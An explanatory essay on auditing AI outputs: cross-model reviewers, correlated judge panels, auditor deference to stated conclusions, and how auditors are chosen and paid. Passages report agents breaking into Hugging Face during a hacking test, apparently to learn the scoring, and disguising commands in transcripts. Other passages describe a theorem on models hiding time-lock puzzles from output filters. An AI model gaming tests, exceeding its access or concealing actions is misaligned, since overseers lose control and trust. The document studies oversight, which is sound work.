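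The same-model reviews also varied a lot, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs. Any two of these runs therefore include at least one that found far fewer errors than the GPT-5.4 run that found 64. The table's top two rows show the highest result for each kind of pair. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of errors and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%. It is reassuring that these ranges don't overlap, but the combinations reuse the same few runs.

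The two reviewers in the best mixed pair found 85 errors between them, including 35 that both found. If they had found errors independently, they would have found 96, with about 24 in common. The overlap was probably larger because some errors were easy for any reviewer and others were hard for both. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

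Which reviewer did better depended on the material. On code, the same model in a fresh session had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On tutorials, the same model scored 24.5% to GPT-5.4's 42.1%, and every outside set-up beat every same-model one. Song didn't test these differences for significance. Based on a keyword search, 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer said that a feature or tool related to the generator didn't exist.

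The same-model records are another weakness. Song dropped one run because its findings appeared in a script. The remaining runs have no raw model output, and in several runs all 30 files carry the same timestamp. Song treats them as unverified. In the first run, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, but the scoring software searched for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct findings and exaggerated the outside reviewer's advantage.

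Song also reanalysed older model outputs from another benchmark, where replacing one of two same-model reviews with an outside one changed the detection rate by half a point. The detection and false-alarm rates rose or fell together, as they would if the outside reviewer flagged some outputs more readily and others less readily. The test used single yes-or-no verdicts on whole responses, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

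### Panels of varied models

An operator could also ask many models and take a majority vote. The usual argument for this is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If every voter is right more often than not and the votes are independent, a larger panel is more reliable. For example, a majority of nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time is right about 90% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. From the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between the errors of two judges, the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

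$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member scored much higher, at 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Judges from different families had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 within families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

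Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with most people may have a defensible reading. But Kohli also tested the panel on a task with fixed answers, where the nine judges were worth about 2.0 votes.

Panels can still be useful. Kohli describes a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges on six datasets. Kohli's explanation is that a panel can beat a typical judge without beating the best one. This helps auditors, who seldom have the answer key needed to find the best judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to validate product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from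 a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

The benefit of adding a judge from a different model family seems to depend on the task and the models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth 3.5 independent votes, and that model family, prompt style and training seed did not simply explain the errors they shared.

More elaborate voting rules have not compensated for much of the lost independence. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that depended on one another or on the model under review. This raised a three-judge panel's accuracy from 84.7% to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone gave 88.1%.

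Disagreement within a panel may be more useful than its verdict. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and 63.1% of the rest. An operator could send the disputed items to a person, although in Kohli's test that would have meant reviewing 681 of 1,000 items.

A panel can't correct a bias that all its members have. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On how natural the language was, the models' scores correlated with each other at 0.36, as the humans' did, but a model's scores correlated with a human's at only 0.21. Judged only by their agreement with each other, the models would have seemed as reliable as people. On the one criterion with a verifiable answer, models and humans correlated at 0.42, close to the 0.47 between humans. Averaging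 more judges moved the scores towards the models' consensus rather than the humans'.

Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, since companies train on much of the same public text and sometimes on one another's outputs. If a false claim is common in that text, every judge on the panel may have learned it. But none of these studies traced a shared error to shared data, and Kuai and colleagues say their method can't identify the cause.

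### An experiment to separate skill from independence

Song had only one generator, so the outside reviewer was always a different model with different skills. Song proposes varying the generator, the reviewer and the context independently. The simplest version needs two models, A and B, each auditing both its own outputs and the other's. The table shows two invented results, with the percentage of errors that each auditor detects:

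| Auditor | Skill alone: A's errors | Skill alone: B's errors | Blind spots too: A's errors | Blind spots too: B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 45 | 35 |

In the first result, A is the better auditor and B's errors are easier to find. When A audits B's outputs instead of B auditing its own, detection rises from 55% to 70%. A researcher who used only B as a generator might attribute this gain to independence. But when B audits A's outputs, detection falls from 60% to 45%, so the average benefit of an outside auditor is zero. In the second result, both models are worse at finding their own errors. Switching to the other auditor adds 35 percentage points for B's outputs and 5 for A's, an average of 20, even though B is still the weaker auditor.

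If $D_{XY}$ is the detection rate of auditor *X* on the errors of generator *Y*, the benefit of independence is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(D_{AB}-D_{BB})+(D_{BA}-D_{AA})\right].$$

Each model audits both its own work and the other's, so differences in overall skill cancel out. Researchers would also have to compare false alarms, or use *d′* instead of the detection rate, in case a model is just less inclined to flag its own work. To test pairs of reviews, they would check whether one review by each model finds more mistakes than two by A, and also more than two by B. Song's mixed pair clearly passed only the first test.

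Experiments should use errors that models made naturally. In Song's experiment, the generator model deliberately planted the errors in separate sessions. A model may find such an error more easily than one that comes from a false fact it learned in training, so Song's result could understate the benefit of using a different model.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) comes close to this design with questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers written by itself and by other models, without knowing which model had written them. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how readily judges accepted each generator's errors, every judge was more likely to accept its own errors. This is the best evidence here that independence matters apart from skill, at least for that kind of question. A judge's general preference for its own outputs could produce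 the same pattern, and a stricter threshold might then correct it. If the cause is something false that the model learned, a stricter threshold is much less likely to help, and the auditor would need a source to check against or a model that didn't learn the same thing.

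## What the auditor should be shown

An auditor can fail because it has too little evidence, or because too much of what it reads is the audited model's own interpretation. If a reader pastes only the vaccine paragraph into a second chatbot, the chatbot has to check the figures from memory. If she adds the trial reports, it can compare the figures with their source. If she pastes the whole conversation, including the first model's claim that it has checked every figure, the second chatbot may accept that claim without checking.

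### Access to the model behind the output

The argument about giving auditors too little evidence comes mostly from audits of whole models. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks each token. White-box access lets the auditor train the model further and inspect everything inside it, including its weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as its code, training data and internal test results.

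Casper and colleagues' main argument is that testing a limited number of inputs can prove that a failure exists but can't rule one out, because the number of possible inputs is vast. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' views. A black-box auditor could compare the answers that conservative and liberal users receive, but might find no difference in the examples tried. A white-box auditor could train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence that the model can't adjust its answers to the user's politics, although a better classifier might have succeeded.

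Casper and colleagues also note that developers who know the black-box tests can change how a model answers them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute for examining its internals, because its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. Outside-the-box information can show the auditor where to look, for instance by revealing which problems the developer never tested for.

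Some people defend black-box audits. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the more modest argument that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, and that stronger access carries more risk. This is compatible with wanting more than the minimum for a rigorous audit.

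The main risk of giving auditors access is a leak. To reduce it, Casper and colleagues suggest having auditors run their tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model's weights, work in a secure room at the company, or sign contracts like those that bind financial auditors. Transcripts can be sensitive too. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sorts the company data it handles into four levels of sensitivity and puts a model's hidden reasoning in the second highest.

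Someone auditing a single output needs much less than this. She may need the request, the documents the model retrieved and a log of its searches, but she can discover that an identifier leads to an eye study without seeing the model's weights. If the paragraph says that no later trial contradicts the figure, she can tell only from the log whether the model looked for one.

### A theorem about outside filters

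Some outputs may be impossible to judge from outside, even with the complete prompt and answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind about filters, which are programs that read a prompt and its answer and block harmful answers. Roughly, for any language model there is a second model, about as fast, and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, even if it uses more computation than the model.

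The proof assumes that there are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to write but take a long time to solve. In the best-known kind, the solver starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times, and finds the remainder on division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. With *r* = 2, *t* = 5 and *n* = 33, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. The puzzle's creator can use a shortcut because they know that 33 = 3 × 11. Squaring five times raises 2 to the power 32, and the creator can replace 32 with 12, its remainder on division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. The result, 2¹² = 4,096, also leaves a remainder of 4 on division by 33. The shortcut is still quick with very large numbers, but everyone else is assumed to have to do the squarings one after another.

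Ball and colleagues' second model hides such a puzzle in the random choices it makes when picking tokens, so its text looks like ordinary output. They define each text's harm by the message locked inside it. They made both the model and the definition only for the proof.

From this and similar results about prompts, they conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that black-box access won't be enough. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, which shows that some possible models would defeat every efficient filter but doesn't show that any existing model does. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often preceded real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a system on the Ethereum blockchain.

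The theorem does not affect most of the checks in an output audit. An auditor can still open a link, recompute a percentage or run Lean's kernel. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to determine. The theorem matters more for outputs whose consequences are hard to judge by reading them, such as their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

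### What OpenAI gave outside investigators

Outside auditors rarely receive a model's complete records, but in one investigation they came fairly close. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

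For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions with their unedited reasoning. METR also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test the new set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board, but they could see only a little over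 90% of it because parts of many transcripts were missing.

With these records, they could establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

The investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one command as another, though every case they found was small and obvious. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the machines it ran on. The agreed scope also left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's own investigation. Readers of the published report see less than the investigators did, because OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning.

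The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, the reviewing model wrote that the first summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. The auditor had the full record in this case, but the record included the agents' justifications.

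### When the evidence names a culprit

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested how much a stated conclusion influences an auditor. The experiment simulated a six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop, with an agent in charge of each step. Arslan put a fault into one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. Each agent reported whether it had noticed a problem, what kind, which step it suspected and on what evidence. A separate auditor model then had to name the step where the fault had entered. The agents were GPT-4.1 Mini in one version and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other, and the main auditor was a mid-sized Qwen3 model.

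In the GPT-4.1 Mini cases where no agent had named the true origin, the auditor found it 4.1% of the time when it read the agents' reports and 60.3% of the time when it read the raw documents instead. A random guess among the five steps would have been right 20% of the time, and always naming the most common origin in those cases would have been right 31% of the time. With the reports, the auditor did worse than guessing because it rarely chose a step that no agent had named. Across all cases, 95% of its answers were steps that some agent had named.

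Those suspicions were often worthless. When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini's agents blamed the first step 95% of the time, wherever the fault was. Arslan measured, in bits, how much the auditor's answers revealed about the fault's true origin. Identifying one of five equally likely steps takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The answers carried 1.073 bits when the auditor read the documents and 0.065 when it read the reports.

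Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so Arslan also gave the auditor the same reports with only one clause deleted, "Suspected origin: step N". The agents' observations stayed in. The table shows how often the auditor named the right step:

| Agents | True origin among their suspicions | With the clause | Without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
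| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

The agents' free-text evidence might have named the right step even without the clause. When Arslan excluded the cases where it did, the gain stayed at 41.2 points for GPT-4.1 Mini's reports and fell from 26.7 to 20.1 points for Claude's. With the clause deleted, the auditor still scored well below the 60.3% it reached with the raw documents, so the clause is only part of the problem.

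Stronger auditors also deferred to the reports. When GPT-4.1 Mini's agents had all missed the true origin, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0% to 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5% to 52.5%. Even without the clause, GPT-5 did worse than the much weaker Qwen3 model. In a second simulation, about software delivery, the Qwen3 auditor gained 47.7 and 61.1 points.

Arslan also ran the auditor on cases with no fault, telling it that there might or might not be one. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude agents. When every agent had stayed silent, it blamed no one in any of the 7,996 cases. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor relays allegations and hardly ever originates them, but a good auditor would also have blamed no one, because none of these cases had a fault.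 A better test would use faulty cases in which every agent stayed silent.

The wording of the instructions can also bias the auditor's conclusion. An earlier version of the instructions stated that someone had introduced a fault. With that wording, the auditor accepted the claim in 62.3% and 83.3% of the fault-free cases where all the agents had been silent. When there was a fault, the auditor's accuracy on GPT-4.1 Mini's reports was also lower with that wording, at 26.0% compared with 38.2% with neutral wording.

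These findings come from simulations. Arslan originally set out to test whether agents who share responsibility for flagging problems flag fewer of them as more companies join the chain, but the data did not support that hypothesis. Arslan labels the test with the deleted clause exploratory, but set the plans for the stronger auditors and the second simulation before collecting data for either.

### How often a conclusion has to be right

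Deleting the agents' conclusions helps when they are wrong and hurts when they are right. Let *p* be the share of cases in which at least one agent has named the true origin. With GPT-4.1 Mini's agents, deleting the clause changes the auditor's accuracy, in percentage points, by

$$\Delta = 41.2\,(1-p) - 14.7\,p = 41.2 - 55.9\,p.$$

This is zero when *p* = 41.2/55.9, or about 74%. The stated conclusion therefore helps the auditor only if it is right more than about 74% of the time. Deleting the clause adds about 13 points if the agents are right half the time, and subtracts about 9 if they are right 90% of the time.

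GPT-4.1 Mini's agents had named the true origin in about 40% of the cases in the table, well below the break-even. For Claude's agents, the same calculation gives a break-even of about 75%, and they had named the true origin in about 73% of cases. Arslan reports that deleting the clause raised overall accuracy from 26.0% to 35.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini's reports and made almost no difference for Claude's. (The overall figures are not weighted averages of the table's rows, so they presumably cover a different set of cases.)

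The 74% break-even is uncertain and varies with the task and the auditor, so other auditors cannot assume it applies to them. Arslan's confidence intervals run from 35.3 to 46.9 points for the gain and from 4.9 to 25.5 for the loss. Combining their extremes would put the break-even between 58% and 91%. In the software simulation, deleting the clause caused no clear loss, so a stated conclusion would have to be right nearly always to be worth including. With one of the stronger auditors, the loss reached 30 points, which implies a break-even well below 74%.

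Arslan recommends measuring how reliable the conclusions are on cases with known answers, and putting observations and conclusions in separate fields so that an operator can hide the conclusions from the auditor. That works only if future cases resemble the test cases.

### Assurances and alarms from software tools

An auditor may also read conclusions from a program that has already analysed the work. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with models that looked for security flaws in C and C++ functions. Each function came in a flawed version and a version that developers had fixed. A program wrote notes on the code, and the researchers falsified some of them. Some of the falsified notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could refute most of these claims by reading the code.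 For example, one false assurance was that line 12 checked whether a number was negative, when that line only returned −1.

False assurances misled several models. deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. The detection rates of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each fell by 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and sometimes raised it. deepseek-chat correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes, apparently because the alarm led it to look for and find the check.

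The models seem to have believed the assurances because they didn't check them. While auditing, deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers when the notes contained false alarms, but in 28% when the notes contained false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. But in this separate check it also rejected 45% of the program's true warnings.

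Rewording the notes did not reliably help. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On a new set it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each note made no difference, even when the line contradicted the note.

Checking the notes in a separate step worked better. The model first compared every note with the code, and the auditor then saw which notes the code contradicted. On functions reserved for a final test, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. For Alibaba's qwen-plus, the gain was 6 points and not statistically significant.

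Deleting every assurance did not protect deepseek-chat from the false evidence, and it lowered the detection rate by 10 points when the notes were true. Removing conclusions therefore does not always help, although it did in Arslan's test. Telling the auditor that the code contradicts a claim worked better than silently leaving the claim out.

### When the audited model can reply

Many audits let the audited side respond before the verdict is final. Krishnan tested this informally in May 2026 and described the results in *Who Audits the Auditors?* on Strange Loop Canon. One model argued for a decision, such as approving a purchase, granting an exception to access rules or certifying a model for release. In each of 150 cases, its evidence fell just short of what a written policy required. A second model, the auditor, gave a private first verdict. In most versions of the test, the first model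 then replied, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

Without a reply, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases. With a reply that added no admissible evidence, it switched from objecting to approving in 12% of cases. Reminding it to stay independent and rely on evidence lowered this to 4%.

In one of the persuaded approvals, a model had met its overall target but done badly for a group of small-business customers. Under the policy, such weaknesses mattered unless the company disclosed them or had an approved remedy. The auditor noticed the gap and was told that the evidence was indeed incomplete, but that certification with a disclosure and later tests would be reasonable. This explanation, without any payment, persuaded the auditor to approve, with its objection attached as a caveat.

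This is weak evidence about how often replies persuade auditors. If the true rate of false approvals without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases would still contain no false approvals about 4% of the time. The drop from 12% to 4% may involve only a few cases. Every case was one the auditor should have rejected, so an auditor that ignored all replies would have had a perfect score, and the test can't measure how often a reply would have corrected a mistaken objection.

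All the approvals that remained after the reminder concerned certifying a model for release. They were most common when the auditor had the raw evidence and the other model could read the auditor's full reasoning and address the exact point in doubt. Hiding that reasoning might make persuasion harder, but it would also prevent an honest respondent from knowing which evidence was missing.

### Choosing the evidence and handling replies

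For the vaccine paragraph, these results suggest first showing the auditor the paragraph, the trial reports and the search log. The reader should probably use a new conversation, partly because an earlier audit and repair can make a model more lenient. If the first model says it has verified all five references, she can leave that claim out or have it checked separately, since auditors tend to accept such assurances.

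Whether the auditor should see the original request is harder to decide. Without the request, an auditor can't tell whether the paragraph respects the five-year limit. But a request such as "explain why the vaccines stopped working" contains a conclusion, and Arslan's first set of instructions shows how readily an auditor can accept one. The reader could ask for two audits, one comparing the claims with the sources and the other comparing the paragraph with the request. This doubles the number of calls, as the separate check in Liu and Gao's test did.

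She could also withhold the first model's explanation until the auditor has given its own verdict. Liu and Gao tried this with the program's notes. It made true notes somewhat more useful but gave little protection against false assurances, so the auditor still has to check the claims.

Krishnan proposes a rule for replies. If the auditor objects that the evidence doesn't support a required point, it may change its verdict only if the reply supplies admissible evidence for that point or the auditor explicitly drops the requirement and says why. The rule would have blocked the approval based on later tests. Krishnan admits the rule is very strict, because a reply can be right without adding any evidence.

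Suppose the auditor flags the correct efficacy of 92.8% because it assumed, as in the earlier example, that the two trial groups were the same size. The first model replies with the actual group sizes. Both numbers were already in the trial report, so the reply contains no new evidence, but the flag is wrong. Under a strict reading of Krishnan's rule, the auditor would have to keep the flag. A more workable rule would let the auditor withdraw a flag if the reply points to something the auditor can check for itself, but only after it redoes the calculation. The auditor would then have to judge which replies meet that condition, and a persuasive reply could influence that judgment too.

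## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Krishnan's experiment, an explanation sometimes persuaded an auditor that had nothing to gain by agreeing. Human auditors and companies that sell audits by models often do have something to gain. A firm that wants repeat business has a reason to find its client's explanations convincing. Krishnan concludes on Strange Loop Canon that an audit's independence comes from the system around the auditing model, not from the model itself.

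Suppose the company behind the vaccine reader's chatbot hires a firm to check 1,000 of its answers. The firm uses another developer's model and starts a new conversation for each answer, so it has model independence and context independence. But the company may have picked the firm because its reports are usually mild. The company can also offer a fee too low to pay for opening every source, or hint that next year's contract depends on this year's findings. If an early finding is embarrassing, it can stop supplying the search logs.

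The company can also influence the result by choosing the sample. Suppose 20% of the chatbot's answers are about health and 30% of those contain an error, compared with 2% of its other answers. The overall error rate is 7.6%. If only 5% of the answers in the company's sample are about health, even an honest auditor will report about 3.4%.

A company that chooses which audits to publish can mislead readers even if every audit is honest and every sample is random. If the true error rate is 10%, audits of 200 answers each will typically differ from it by about two percentage points. A company that commissions five such audits and publishes only the one with the lowest error rate will report about 7.5% on average.

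### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid, run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Under a scheme dating from 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

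The scheme already had rules against abuse. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But the plants still chose and paid them. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

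The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a reformed system. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

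Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Only 55.7% of the repeat readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors had reported 84.5% as within it, a gap of 28.8 points. Under the reformed system, the figures were about 61.5% and 66.9%, a gap of 5.4 points. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they detected at most about 35% of violations under the old system and 86% under the reformed one.

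Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings under the old system fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Under the reformed system, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell in that range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the reformed system, so better firms joining the reform can't be the only explanation for the improvement.

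About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the other plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants stood to lose the most from an accurate report. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the drop depends on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

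The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but something else may have changed between the two years. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, paying auditors from a central fund would not stop plants from looking for a lenient one. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the audit.

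### What carries over to AI outputs

Some of these reforms would be easier to apply to AI outputs than to factories. A second auditor can recheck exactly the text the first one read, while a plant's emissions can change between the audit and the recheck. Customers or a regulator could pay for the audits from a common fund and randomly select the answers to be audited.

Auditors of outputs would also be easier to test. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They used repeat readings as a substitute. With outputs, the organiser of an audit can plant errors, as Song did, and mix the altered paragraphs with ordinary ones. A lenient auditor would then miss errors the organiser knows about.

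Paying auditors for accuracy is harder to copy, because many audits of outputs involve more judgment than measuring a pollutant. Raters may apply the same scale differently, and even specialists make mistakes in their own fields. If an auditor's pay depends on matching a second opinion, the auditor has a reason to predict that opinion and could lose money for a correct answer that differs from it. Paying for accuracy would probably work best for narrow questions, such as whether a cited paper contains a particular figure.

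The fall in emissions in Gujarat is only an analogy for what AI audits might achieve. Gujarat had legal limits on emissions and a regulator that enforced them, and about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity supply as a penalty in the year before the experiment. The new American laws on AI audits set no maximum share of wrong answers for a chatbot, so an honest report would give the chatbot's developer less reason to act than the plants had.

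Random assignment also works best with a large pool of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the experiment. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking help from a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. If companies and evaluators all know each other, assigning evaluators at random may not change much. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

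### The case for cooperation

Some audits may be worth having even if the audited company chose the auditor, because the company can offer much better access. Its staff know which logs exist, what an odd entry means and which tests went badly. A hostile outsider can check the answers she receives, but not the answers other people received or the searches behind them. The journalists and fact-checkers who audited chatbots chose their own questions, but they worked from the answers, not the companies' internal records.

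Cooperation can give an auditor access to a developer's tools and staff, as it has for METR at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

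Mökander and colleagues link an auditor's independence to objectivity, but their scheme would be hard to run without the developer's help. Its governance, model and application audits each draw on the results of the others. The researchers leave open who should conduct these audits, and they expect AI companies, policymakers and civil rights groups to negotiate over the wider system.

Evaluators can lose some of their access if it depends on goodwill. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators who rely on talking to staff will learn less if staff are afraid to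 talk to them.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors can have good access even when the audited party doesn't choose them. Auditors under both systems entered the plants and took samples, and the reform changed who selected and paid them. Anthropic likens its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR, whereas banks don't choose their inspectors.

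### The arrangements of 2026

In 2026, Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits, and the largest American developers made their own promises. Some of these arrangements are more binding than others, but they mostly let the company choose its auditor.

| Arrangement | Status | What the auditor examines | Who chooses the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Compliance with safety and disclosure duties, and internal controls | The developer |
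| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration from 2029 | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law | The audited company, unless another law provides otherwise |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety practices | The company |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary | Models, safety practices and incidents, including some records of what models did | The company |

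Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of developers of the most advanced models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits this requirement to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the findings. But an auditor can still hope that the developer will rehire it. Auditors in Gujarat misreported even though the state limited repeat work to three years.

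The Illinois auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the report and sends that version to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy.

The required safety plans concern catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if its chatbot gave thousands of readers the wrong vaccine figures. Akerman, another law firm, notes that the law doesn't on its face give Illinois the power to judge whether models or outputs are good or bad.

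California's law, which the governor signed on 9 September, regulates auditors but doesn't itself require any company to have an audit. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, and people conducting an audit may not seek a job with the audited company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Under the final version, reasonable payment for an audit does not by itself count as a conflict of interest.

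The California auditor must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access it received, which would help readers judge the findings. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed SB 813, which covers how outside organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law.

The White House accord commits its six signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that evaluators may have conflicts of interest and have no uniform rules to rely on when they deal with these much more powerful companies.

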